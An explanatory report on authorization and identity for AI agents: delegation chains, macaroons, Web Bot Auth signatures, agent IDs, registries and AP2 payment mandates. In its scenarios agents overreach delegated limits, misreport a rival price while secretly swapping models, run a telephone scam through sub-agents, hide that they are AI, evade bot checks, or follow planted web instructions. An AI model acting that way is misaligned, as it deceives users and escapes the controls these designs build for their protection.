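On 20 January the chat agent accepts an offer of $57. The provider compares link 2 with link 1 and finds that it allows the same acts, with a lower price limit and an earlier expiry date. Link 3 allows one fewer act than link 2, keeps the same price limit and expires sooner. Each link stays within the limits of the one before it, so the offer, which is within link 3's limits, is within the limits of them all.

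Now suppose link 3 allows $59:

| Link | Highest monthly price | Compared with the link before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | |
| 2 | $58 | Narrower |
| 3 | $59 | Wider, so the chain fails |

The negotiating agent had a limit of $58 but tried to give the chat agent a limit of $59. A provider that compared the chat agent's limit only with Ana's would miss this error, because $59 is still below her $60. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system for enforcing signed mandates in which a sub-mandate is valid only if it is narrower than the mandate it comes from, and the verifier must check every signature and every narrowing step. Under that rule, the provider refuses even the $57 offer, because the chat agent has no valid mandate.

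Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids the problem differently. Trusted infrastructure, not the agent, computes each new scope as the overlap between the previous scope and what the next agent's role allows. The chat agent would end up with $58. This is more forgiving, but refusing the chain draws attention to an agent that tried to delegate more authority than it had.

Each link in the chain may add conditions but not drop them, the reverse of the rule for permissions. If Ana wants to confirm any new contract herself, *Mandato* doesn't let her agent appoint a sub-agent that can sign one without asking her.

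The rule protects only limits that are recorded in the credentials. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to one person. The system records this correctly, but then issues a credential that grants only a general permission to "send mail". They point out that the mail service can validate this credential correctly and still allow a message the user never approved. Ana's $60 limit could be lost in the same way if one of the agents converted her grant into an ordinary "plan:change" token. Every later link would be no wider than that token, but none would include a price limit.

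### Nested actors

OAuth's token exchange standard can record a chain by placing one "act" field inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "ana-4471",
  "act": {
    "sub": "chat-agent-03",
    "act": {
      "sub": "negotiator-12",
      "act": { "sub": "ana-agent-01" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, which is making the request, and the earlier actors follow from most recent to oldest. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, services must base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main fields. The earlier actors are listed for information only.

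The token exchange standard allows tokens to record the original chain in nested fields but doesn't require it, so Prakash goes too far in writing that token exchange leaves no record of the chain. The more serious limitation is that the nested fields contain identities but not scopes. The provider can see that the negotiating agent was involved but not that it had a $58 limit, so it has to trust the authorization server to have narrowed the permissions correctly.

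### Credentials that any holder can narrow

With token exchange, an agent has to go back to the server for each narrower token. Macaroons, which Google researchers published in 2014, let the holder do it alone. They rely on a keyed fingerprint, F, which depends on a secret as well as on the message. The provider keeps a secret k and computes:

- t₀ = F(k, "ana-4471")
- t₁ = F(t₀, "price at most 60")

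It gives Ana's agent the account identifier, the price condition and t₁. To hire the negotiating agent at $58, Ana's agent uses t₁ as the secret for the next step:

- t₂ = F(t₁, "price at most 58")

It passes on both conditions and t₂, but not t₁. When the negotiating agent presents them, the provider starts from k, repeats the three steps and compares its result with t₂. If the negotiating agent deletes the $58 condition, the provider's calculation ends at t₁, which doesn't match t₂. To pass the check without that condition, the negotiating agent would need t₁, which it can't work out from t₂ because F can't be run backwards. It could add a condition such as "price at most 70", but the $58 condition would still apply, since every condition has to hold.

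Checking a macaroon requires k, and anyone who has k can also make new macaroons, so Prakash describes every verifier as a potential forger. This drawback does not matter when Ana's own provider both makes and checks the macaroon, but it rules out showing the same macaroon to a rival provider.

### A single function for the whole check

Saavedra Martinez writes the verifier's job as one function:

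Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false

For Ana's chain, the inputs would be:

- **C, the credentials:** the statement of who Ana is.
- **π, the proof:** the chat agent's signature on the provider's random number.
- **Δ, the delegation chain:** the three grants from Ana to the chat agent.
- **P, the policy:** the provider's own rules, such as which issuers it accepts and how long a chain may be.
- **S, the status:** what the provider knows about revocation, and how recent that knowledge is.

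The answer is true only if every check passes. Two companies can reach different answers from the same credentials because each sets its own P. The answer can also change over time. A chain that passed on 9 January should fail on 11 January if Ana withdrew her grant in between, even though C, π and Δ are unchanged.

Saavedra Martinez built a prototype and sent it 1,200 synthetic requests with up to three delegation links. All of them were meant to succeed, and the prototype handled them all correctly. Verification took about 7 milliseconds with no delegation and 51 with three links, or roughly 14 more for each link. Recording chains on a simulated blockchain added about 24 milliseconds to the total time, and Saavedra Martinez made that part optional. Separate tests covered tampered signatures, widened scopes and broken chains. The prototype skipped the BBS+ signature check, so its timings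 for that format are too low.

Revocation is more complicated for a chain of delegations than for one credential. Suppose Ana's agent stops using the negotiating agent. Revoking the negotiating agent's own identity credential would also cut it off from all its other customers. Liu, Yu and Jiang note in *VERA* (2026) that conventional certificate revocation can cancel a credential but not a single delegation between two parties. Their system revokes the delegation itself. An agent that several others have authorized keeps its access as long as one independent chain of delegations to it is still valid.

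### AIP

Prakash's AIP records the whole chain of delegation in one token. The person's system signs the token's first block, which sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with narrower terms and a stated purpose. These are public-key signatures, so anyone can check them without a shared secret.

In Prakash's example, a person lets a coordinating agent search and send email for 30 minutes and spend up to $5. The coordinator delegates to a research agent, allowing it only to search and lowering the spending limit to $1. The search service checks both signatures and confirms that the second block grants less authority than the first. Afterwards the research agent can add a block recording the result and the cost, though by default this record is only self-reported.

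Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking five of them takes less than a millisecond. In a trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of a task that took about 2.75 seconds.

Prakash also ran 600 attacks, 100 each of six kinds, and AIP rejected them all. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but did not stop agents that delegated too many times or agents that left the purpose blank. AIP itself introduces the rules against those two, so ordinary tokens had no such rules to enforce. The comparison shows that AIP's software applies its own rules, but it isn't evidence about attackers who find a way around them.

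Despite their name, someone who captures one of these "invocation-bound" tokens can still replay it until it expires. Blackburn and colleagues' stricter design requires each payment to have a single-use credential containing a fingerprint of the exact transaction, including the payee and the amount. If either changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the payment system rejects the payment. Payment mandates, another family of signed records, also tie permission to particular purchases.

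### Limits that several agents share

Suppose Ana asks for one new contract, and her agent sends two negotiators to two rival companies. Each negotiator has a valid delegation chain and a limit of $58 a month. If both succeed, Ana has two contracts and could pay up to $116 a month. Both negotiators stayed within their scope, and the companies could not have found the problem by checking the credentials more carefully.

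AIP doesn't prevent this. Its ceilings apply to each token separately, and Prakash leaves the running total to the software that manages the agents. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) adds the missing rule that the amounts an agent reserves for its sub-agents, plus what it keeps, may not exceed what it had left. A limit of one contract can't be divided, so under this rule Ana's agent could let only one negotiator sign, though the other could collect quotes.

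Blackburn and colleagues enforce shared limits by reserving part of the budget before each payment. Checking the balance and reserving the money have to happen as one step, or two requests could read the same balance and both go ahead.

Even this can fail if a message gets lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments, one each for workers A and B:

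1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply never arrives.
3. The controlling software assumes that A has failed and returns A's share to the budget.
4. B spends that share as well.
5. A's original payment goes through after all.

The agents have now made three payments on a budget of two. Zhu and Wang propose keeping A's share reserved until someone confirms what happened, which means some money may stay frozen indefinitely. In their tests, which included deliberate crashes and lost connections, payments stayed within the budget. Their guarantee assumes that every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules. Ana's two rival companies share no such gateway, so her own agent's software would have to count the payments.

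### One unverifiable agent in the middle

Zhou proves that if nobody can verify the behaviour of one agent in the middle of a chain, nobody can fully verify the work of any agent after it. This is less alarming than it sounds, because "verify" here means confirming that the agent really ran the AI model it declared. One way to do this is to run that model again on the same input and compare the outputs.

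If the negotiating agent secretly used a different model and reported that the cheapest rival charges $62, the chat agent would rely on this figure and all the signatures would still be valid. An auditor could rerun the chat agent and confirm that it handled the figure faithfully, but the rerun would not show where the figure came from.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, it is harder to determine which agents can be rerun at all. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and found large differences in how closely they reproduced their own earlier output. On a scale where 1 means identical text, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Zhou recommends putting the more repeatable models in the middle of chains and the less repeatable ones at the end.

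Even if the broadband provider can't verify the agent, it can still establish that Ana granted the power, that each link narrowed it, and that the offer is within the last link's limits. An unverifiable agent may accept a poor deal, but the chain doesn't authorize it to accept $65. Rerunning a model wouldn't reveal a malicious instruction planted in its input, because the model would probably follow the instruction again.

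### Tying the first link to a real person

A valid chain shows that Ana authorized the agent only if the key at its start is hers. The simplest way to establish this is for Ana to log in to her provider's website and register the public key that verifies her grants. This is only as secure as her login, and it doesn't help a company where she has no account.

Some companies need to know only that a real person is behind an agent, not who that person is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials for this in 2024. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, which the person can use on different websites without the websites being able to link the visits. A company could use these credentials to limit a trial offer to one per person, even if Ana had ten agents asking for it. It would still need to know who Ana is to run a credit check or put her name on a contract.

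A government digital wallet can supply the name. It is usually a phone app that holds official credentials and requires a PIN or fingerprint before using them. This check also makes it harder for an agent to write a grant in Ana's name. Under the EU's 2024 digital identity regulation, every member state must offer a wallet by the end of 2026.

Under the EU regulation, a wallet can identify someone as representing another person or a company, and credential issuers must be able to check powers of representation against public records. This suits a company director or a court-appointed guardian, whose powers are likely to be in an official register. It doesn't work for Ana's agent, because the representative has to be a human being and no public register lists the permission Ana gave to renegotiate a broadband bill.

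If Ana lived in the EU, she could still use the wallet herself to prove who she is and sign documents electronically. Her electronic signatures would have the same legal effect as handwritten ones and would be free for private use. She could sign a grant that names her agent's key and sets the $60 limit, which would give the provider strong evidence that the grant came from her.

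## How an agent shows which software it is and who runs it

Ana's grant names a key, and her agent can prove that it holds that key. The broadband provider still doesn't know what software is using the key or which company runs that software, and it has practical reasons to ask. If the agent malfunctions and requests a price a thousand times a minute, the provider can block that key, but only the operator can fix the fault, which may affect thousands of other customers' agents too.

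### IDs for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, compares AI systems with aircraft. Each aircraft has its own tail number, which an inspector can use to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incidents. An AI system's ID would similarly consist of a unique string, called the identifier, and attributes, which can be any information about the system.

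The identifier would refer to an instance, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session with one user. For the session in which Ana's agent negotiates, the ID might look like this:

```
identifier:   bargain-agent-v3 : session-88120
system card:  (link)
incidents:    (link to reports about bargain-agent-v3)
created by:   none
has created:  chat-agent-v1 : session-90417
```

A system card is the developer's description of a system and its test results. Ana's name does not appear, because Chan and colleagues think attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure.

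The operator would issue the ID, since it starts each session and can assign the session a number. Someone who runs an agent at home, like the reporter with the cloned voice, would need to get an ID from another source. The paper leaves this problem open but suggests Let's Encrypt, a service that automated issuing website certificates, as a possible model.

The provider would receive the ID with the agent's requests, and Ana could see it in the agent's app. Auditors and regulators might get it later, from records or from someone who had received it. The operator could show different attributes to different readers but couldn't stop them from passing those attributes on.

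Before relying on an ID, the provider would need to know that nobody had altered it in transit, that the operator it names had issued it, and that it belonged to this session. A signature can establish the first two. Establishing that the ID belongs to the session is harder, because an impostor could attach a well-behaved agent's genuine ID to a different agent, so the operator would have to tie the ID to the messages the session sends. Even then, the attributes could be out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card.

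In one of the paper's scenarios, someone tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and it creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make the calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and ask its operator who the user was, perhaps with a warrant. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might do this anyway by tracing network addresses, in which case IDs would only save time. A scammer could also choose an operator that issues no IDs, unless the telephone company required one.

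The paper recommended limited experiments, mainly with agents that move money or contact people, and argued that services should still admit agents without IDs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) repeats the proposal and warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

### Software and running copies

A bank can recognise Ana from one year to the next because she has the same face and fingerprints. *AI Identity*, the April 2026 survey, explains why an agent has no equivalent. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them and run many identical agents. The same model can also respond differently to the same input. Many agents keep no memory between sessions, so there may be nothing to connect an agent in one session with the agent in the next.

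Many copies of an agent can run at once, and unlike copies of an ordinary program such as a calculator, they can behave differently, because what each one does depends on what its user has told it and what it has read. If one copy of Ana's agent reads a web page with a planted instruction, that copy may be dangerous while thousands of others are fine.

*AI Identity* separates four things that people may mean by an agent's identity:

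| Kind of identity | In Ana's case | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI model behind her agent | Until the developer retrains it |
| Agent | The product built on the model, with its instructions and tools | A session or a task |
| Workload | The copy running on one server at 10:20 | Often only while the task runs |
| Delegated | The power Ana gave it | As long as her grant |

Companies already have good tools for the workload row. One of them, SPIFFE, checks certain properties of a running program and then gives it a short-lived certificate. According to *AI Identity*, this "authenticates the container and not the content". Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE can show which machine or container is running, but not which model weights are inside.

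Ramil and colleagues worry that an operator could register an agent, build a good reputation for it and then secretly swap the model. They propose recording a fingerprint of the model and checking whether the agent's later behaviour matches its declared performance. Checking this will be difficult when a model's output varies a lot between runs, as it did for some models in Zhou's tests.

The provider needs this much detail only for some purposes. It needs to reach the operator to stop a flood of requests, but investigating one strange negotiation requires knowing which running copy took part. Flanagan observes that different purposes call for very different information about an agent, and that some may not require identifying it at all.

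### User-agent strings and network addresses

The oldest way for software to identify itself on the web is the user-agent string, a line of text sent with a request that usually gives the name and version of a browser. An operator can put its agent's name there, but any other program can send the same string.

An agent may have an honest reason to present itself as Chrome. Many agents use Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that an agent may have reason to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, while still letting websites tell its traffic apart.

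Websites can also check the network address a request comes from. The operator publishes a list of its agents' addresses, and the website rejects any request that uses the agent's name but comes from elsewhere. An address is much harder to fake than a name, because the website sends its reply to that address. But the lists soon go out of date, because agents often run on rented cloud servers, and cloud companies share addresses between customers and reassign them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). An operator can buy its own addresses, but these are expensive and may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. If Ana's agent runs on her laptop, it uses her home connection, whose address won't be on any operator's list.

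Many operators don't offer websites even these checks. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025:

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Publishes a stable user-agent string and address ranges | 7 |
| Uses a Chrome-like string and a home or local address | 6 |
| Signs its web requests | 1 |
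| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Gives no clear statement about how it accesses websites | 16 |

These figures describe what is documented, because Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behaved. Some of the 21 may disclose that they are AI even though their operators have not documented it. The 30 also include 13 business platforms, which generally leave disclosure to the companies that use them.

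At least one company, Browser Use, markets its agent as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, takes a milder position, arguing that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant and so need not follow the instructions that websites publish for automated crawlers. Amazon objected to Comet not identifying itself as an agent, and the dispute went to court.

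### Signing each web request

Web Bot Auth replaces the copied name with a signature. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a 2024 internet standard for signing parts of a web request. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the current draft.

Suppose the company that runs Ana's agent, called Agent Maker here, adopts it. First it creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on its own website. Its agents then sign each request they send. When Ana's agent accepts the $58 offer, a simplified version of the request might begin like this:

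```
POST /change-plan
Host: broadband-provider
Signature-Agent: agent-maker
Signature-Input: covers Host and Signature-Agent;
                 created 10:20:00; expires 10:21:00;
                 key K7; tag web-bot-auth
Signature: (made with Agent Maker's private key)
```

The provider, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, then does the following:

1. It reads the Signature-Agent line and fetches the key file from Agent Maker's website, unless it already has a recent copy.
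2. It finds key K7 in the file.
3. It checks the signature against the parts of the request that the signature covers.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.
5. It decides how to treat a request from Agent Maker.

The provider doesn't need an account with Agent Maker or any earlier contact, but it must record which website each key came from. If it stored keys without their websites, an attacker could publish a key on another site, sign with it and name Agent Maker as the sender, and the provider would believe it. Agent Maker would have no way of noticing, because nobody would have fetched its file.

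A check can also end without a clear answer, for example when Agent Maker's website is down. Meunier and Major recommend treating such a request as unverified rather than invalid. They also caution against drawing conclusions from a missing signature. Most web requests don't have one, so its absence doesn't show that the sender is human or that it is hiding anything.

#### What the signature proves

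A valid signature proves that someone with a key published on Agent Maker's website signed the listed parts of the request. If the provider already knows that the website belongs to Agent Maker, the signature is good evidence of who operates the agent. Meunier and Major, however, write that the signature establishes "nothing about who operates the Agent", since a web address doesn't show who runs it. A scammer could register an address that looks like Agent Maker's and sign every request correctly.

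The signature proves nothing about Ana, because Agent Maker's agents would sign the same way for her, her neighbour or someone who had stolen her password. The draft explicitly leaves out authorization, delegation and the authentication of people, so the provider still needs an access token or credential to find out whether Ana allowed the change.

The signature may not even prove what the agent asked for. It has to cover the website the request is going to, but the draft makes most other parts optional. In the example above, it doesn't cover the path, "/change-plan", or the price, which is in the body of the request. Until the signature expires, someone who obtained a copy of it could attach it to a different request to the same provider. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading requests in transit, so the main risk comes from systems that handle them after decryption, such as an intermediary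 or a logging system. Agent Maker can close most of this gap by also signing the path and a fingerprint of the body.

A short signature lifetime also helps. The draft recommends at most 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before.

The scheme has no proper way to revoke a key. If someone steals Agent Maker's private key, the company can remove the matching public key from its file, but websites will accept the stolen key until they next refresh their copies of it. The sample file in the draft lets websites keep a copy for a day.

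### Who signs, and who checks

The IETF's working group on Web Bot Auth adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, by which time companies had been using the method for over a year. The Index had found only one agent that signed its requests at the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Others have since started, according to Rijo's guide and Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*:

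| Operator | What it signs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT agent |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent, as an experiment |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, with one key for the whole service |
| Meta | A few requests from Muse, since about 12 October 2026 |

Google still advises websites to rely mainly on network addresses and to treat signatures as extra evidence. Amazon uses a single key for Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run their agents, so the signature identifies Amazon's service but not the company using it. A website that blocked the key because of one bad agent would also block every other agent on the service. Amazon plans to add separate keys for its customers.

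Cloudflare verifies signatures across its network, but operators must register their key files with Cloudflare before their traffic counts as verified. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support for these signatures, and Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes on the same kind of signature.

Meta's slow start matters because Muse sends most of the AI agent requests that one security firm observes, according to *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026). For now, a website that accepted only signed agents would turn away much of the genuine agent traffic. Most of the agent requests the firm saw in one month went to product and search pages rather than checkout. A shop generally doesn't need anyone's permission to show a product page, so knowing who operates the agent may be enough there.

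Many websites check very little. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of them let all ten through, as reported in Rijo (2026), *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*. On those sites an agent gets in whether or not it identifies itself. According to the same report, AI requests to login pages, where an agent with a borrowed password would start, rose eightfold in six months.

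None of these figures measures how often software falsely claims to be a known agent. That rate is hard to determine because a copied user-agent string is identical to the real one, and a missing signature doesn't show that a request is fake as long as Meta leaves most of Muse's own requests unsigned. Websites should be able to produce better figures as signing becomes more common.

Signing is also voluntary. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to detect agents that operate a browser, describes signatures as harder to fake than older methods but ineffective against agents that don't identify themselves. These agents' reasoning abilities also help them solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. To find undeclared agents, a provider has to rely on visitors' behavior, which can suggest that a visitor is an agent but can't prove it.

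### How agents introduce themselves to each other

If the provider also uses an agent for sales, Ana's agent has to find it and decide whether it is genuine. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, the organization behind it, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. Ana's agent would read the card before sending its first message.

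The agent that receives requests publishes the card, so the card helps Ana's agent recognise the provider's agent. The provider doesn't automatically get a card in return and still has to identify Ana's agent from a token or credential.

The publisher can sign the card, but a fraudulent sales agent can also sign a card that describes the agent as the provider's official representative. *AI Identity* classes A2A's signing as a check against tampering only, and notes that the protocol leaves identity and authorization decisions to other systems. Staufer and colleagues found that only 6 of the 30 agents supported A2A, and all six were business platforms, while 20 supported the Model Context Protocol.

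#### Registries and who vouches for them

Agents can look each other up in a registry. Existing designs differ in whose claims the reader has to trust.

Cloudflare first published a proposed registry format for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (IETF, 2026), a draft that develops this format, has each operator write a card stating who it is, what its agent is for, how many requests to expect and which keys it uses. (This is a different card from A2A's.) The stated purpose is only the operator's claim. A registry can list the addresses of operators' key files instead of the keys themselves. The website then fetches each key from the operator, so the registry's maintainer can't substitute a false key but could still include a fraudulent operator.

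The Agent Name Service looks up an agent's location by its name, much as the internet's domain name system does for websites. Ramil and colleagues examine a framework built around it, in which outside issuers vouch for what each agent can do. An agent's entry includes a fingerprint of its model, but nothing checks that the agent is still running that model. An attacker who took over an issuer could approve a different model, and the entry would still look valid to anyone checking it.

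Other registries use a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls. A blockchain makes entries hard to alter secretly, but it doesn't show that they were true when they were made. Ramil and colleagues assume in their analysis that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Binding Agent ID*, that existing registries can help others find an agent and check its description but don't tie its actions to a person who is liable for them. In their system, which makes that link, Ana would first prove who she is to an approved institution and register her agent on a blockchain. The agent would check her face or another biometric before working for her. When it approached the provider, it would present a credential stating its permissions and a zero-knowledge proof that it was running the registered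 program for its registered owner. The proof wouldn't reveal her name to the provider.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype in which checking a proof took milliseconds. A thief who copied the agent's key could sign as the agent, but would fail the proof if they ran different software. Checking the proof, like rerunning a model, would not detect a planted instruction.

### NIST's work on agent identity

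The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance that companies and agencies widely follow. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a planned demonstration project. In it, the centre asked companies how they use agents, what worries them and what support they see for protocols such as MCP.

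The NIST concept paper's basic premise was that companies should treat an agent as an identifiable entity, not as anonymous automation running on shared credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists among the paper's questions what information an agent's identity should include, whether the identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organization.

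The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from 27 August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo discuss what NIST learned. Like South, they object to people sharing their own passwords with agents. According to *AI Identity*, 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as having identities of their own.

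Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. For agents inside a company, they consider OAuth and SPIFFE a sound starting point. An agent on an employee's laptop is harder to manage, because it often runs under the employee's account and so impersonates the employee.

Consumer agents such as Ana's are harder still, because the provider has little or no control over how they identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is looking at agent credentials bound to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early-stage. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

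They also point out that agents could collect passwords their users never meant to give them. MCP's elicitation feature lets software ask the user for more information during a task. This is useful for asking Ana whether she wants a new router, but software could also use it to ask for her password. MCP's rules warn against using it for sensitive information.

NIST has not yet issued standards specifically for agents. It plans more posts, an online collection of resources, and formal publications. The next post will cover principles for designing agent identity.

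### What an identifier reveals about a person

An identifier that helps a provider recognise Ana's agent can also help companies track Ana. Flanagan worries that services will link a person's activities in different parts of life. Someone might use one agent to look for affordable housing, manage an illness and find new work without telling a current client. Each service needs only the details of its own request. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, the services could combine their records and learn things the person never told any of them.

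Chan and colleagues compare the risk of tracking people through their agents' identifiers to that of cookies, which websites have used for years to track people across the internet. Records of agents' activity could reveal more, since an agent's requests may include a person's aims and limits. Chan and colleagues add that companies could use a persistent identifier to influence a particular person's agent, for example by tailoring sales messages to it. Services might also rank users by their agents' past behavior and unfairly refuse some of them.

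Web Bot Auth limits this by identifying the operator. If a million people use Agent Maker's agent and it signs for all of them with one key, the signature doesn't distinguish Ana from the rest. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual. They also recommend changing keys and avoiding permanent identifiers where possible.

That protection depends on the number of users. If Ana ran her own agent and published a key on her own website, every site the agent visited could use the key to recognise her. Amazon's plan for separate customer keys would let websites block one bad customer without blocking the rest, but it would also make each customer easier to follow.

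Session-level IDs, as Chan and colleagues propose, could prevent long-term tracking if the agent gets a new one for each task. The operator would keep a private record of which user each ID belonged to, which investigators could request if something went wrong. Ana's privacy would then depend on the operator, and someone might break into its records or a government might demand too many of them. Frequent new IDs would also let an agent hide its past bad behavior.

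Even when a zero-knowledge proof hides an owner's name, others may still be able to tell which agents belong to that owner. In the system that Lin and colleagues propose, each agent's public entry refers to its owner's entry. The owner's entry doesn't have to reveal a name, but anyone could see that two agents belonged to the same person. If one agent gave a shop that person's name, the shop could connect the name to the other agent. Using a different pseudonym for each company, as South and colleagues suggest, would avoid this, as long as nothing else in the requests identified Ana.

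Flanagan suggests that services be more selective about what they ask for. A website can learn that a visitor is an agent without learning whose agent it is. The danger is that the information exchanged to establish trust in the agent could identify the person anyway.

### Identity and intent

A different criticism is that identifying an agent is of limited use. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the identity layer now being built for agents will show a website who is visiting but "won't tell you whether to open the door". An agent from a well-known operator may be comparing prices for a customer or copying the whole catalogue for a competitor, and its signature would be equally valid in both cases.

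An agent's identity is an even weaker guide to its behavior than ordinary software's is. *AI Identity* points out that a credential verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Even if the operator is honest and the software is genuine, the agent may have misunderstood its user.

Web Bot Auth lets an agent add a line describing its intent and sign it. The website can then be sure which operator's agent made the statement, but a dishonest agent can still sign a false one.

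A verified identity lets a website recognize a party it has dealt with before, which Meunier and Major describe as their first aim. The site's owner can then slow down an operator whose agents send too many requests, complain to the operator, or block it if nothing improves. These responses work best against operators with a reputation to protect. A dishonest operator can switch to a new web address, and the protocol is not designed to prevent this.

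Being identifiable can also disadvantage an honest agent. Flanagan notes that an agent threatens some companies' business models if it compares prices and buys exactly what its user needs, without seeing ads or upgrade offers. A company could use the signature to block such agents, which would give their operators a reason to stop signing.

For many decisions, the provider can manage without knowing the agent's intent, because it can check the request against Ana's grant.

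## Signed payment mandates

Suppose Ana needs a router for her new broadband plan and lets her agent spend up to $120 on one. The agent could enter her card number on a shop's website. The number identifies the account to charge, but a thief or an agent that had misunderstood her could enter the same number.

Payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. When an agent pays instead, the shop wants evidence that Ana ordered this router, in case she later disputes the charge, and her bank wants evidence that she agreed to the payment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that card payments don't routinely include a record of what a customer authorized an agent to do.

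A mandate is a signed record of that consent. Ana can approve a particular purchase, or she can set limits in advance and let the agent buy while she is asleep. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers both cases. Google published the first version in September 2025, and the current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026.

### Two mandates for one purchase

AP2 divides Ana's consent between two documents. The checkout mandate covers what she is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use AP2 within a wider shopping standard called the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds.

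AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, although one company can fill several of them:

- The **shopping agent** finds the router, fills the cart and drafts the mandates.
- The **trusted surface** is the screen where Ana reads and approves them.
- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
- The **merchant** sells the router.
- The **merchant's payment processor** collects the money.

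The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface therefore can't use a language model, and every check has to run in ordinary, predictable code so that persuasive text from the agent can't override a $120 limit.

Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers one finished cart at an exact price, while an open one sets limits for a cart that doesn't exist yet. Who signs depends on whether Ana is there:

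| Document | Ana approves the purchase | The agent buys later |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | None needed | Ana, through the trusted surface |
| Cart | The merchant | The merchant |
| Closed mandates | Ana, through the trusted surface | The agent |

### Tying the mandates to the cart

When the agent reaches the checkout, the merchant signs the cart, including the items and the total price. The agent's software computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the signed cart and puts it in both closed mandates. Real fingerprints in AP2 are usually 43 characters long, but a short invented one shows the idea:

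```
signed cart:       1 router, $109, Router Shop
checkout mandate:  checkout_hash  = 7c1e
payment mandate:   transaction_id = 7c1e
```

If someone replaces the router with a cheaper model or adds a delivery charge, the cart's fingerprint changes and the mandates no longer match it. For the same reason, nobody can attach Ana's payment mandate to a different cart.

The payment companies receive the fingerprint but don't need to see the cart. AP2 requires merchants to use a signature scheme with a random element, so two carts with the same router at the same price get different fingerprints. Like the random numbers in SD-JWT, the randomness stops a company from working out the contents by computing the fingerprints of likely carts.

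### When Ana approves the purchase

If Ana is using her phone when the agent finds the router, the trusted surface shows her the cart and the price. She confirms with a face scan or something similar, and the trusted surface signs both closed mandates. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token. The agent then gives the merchant this token and the checkout mandate.

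The merchant now has evidence that Ana approved this exact cart. But according to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose, because Ana is looking at the purchase anyway. Mandates are more useful when the agent makes a purchase while she is away.

### When the agent buys later

AP2's documentation gives the example of someone who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. Ana's request is similar. She wants one of two router models, from either of two shops, for no more than $120. Adapted from the sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and simplified, her open payment mandate might look like this:

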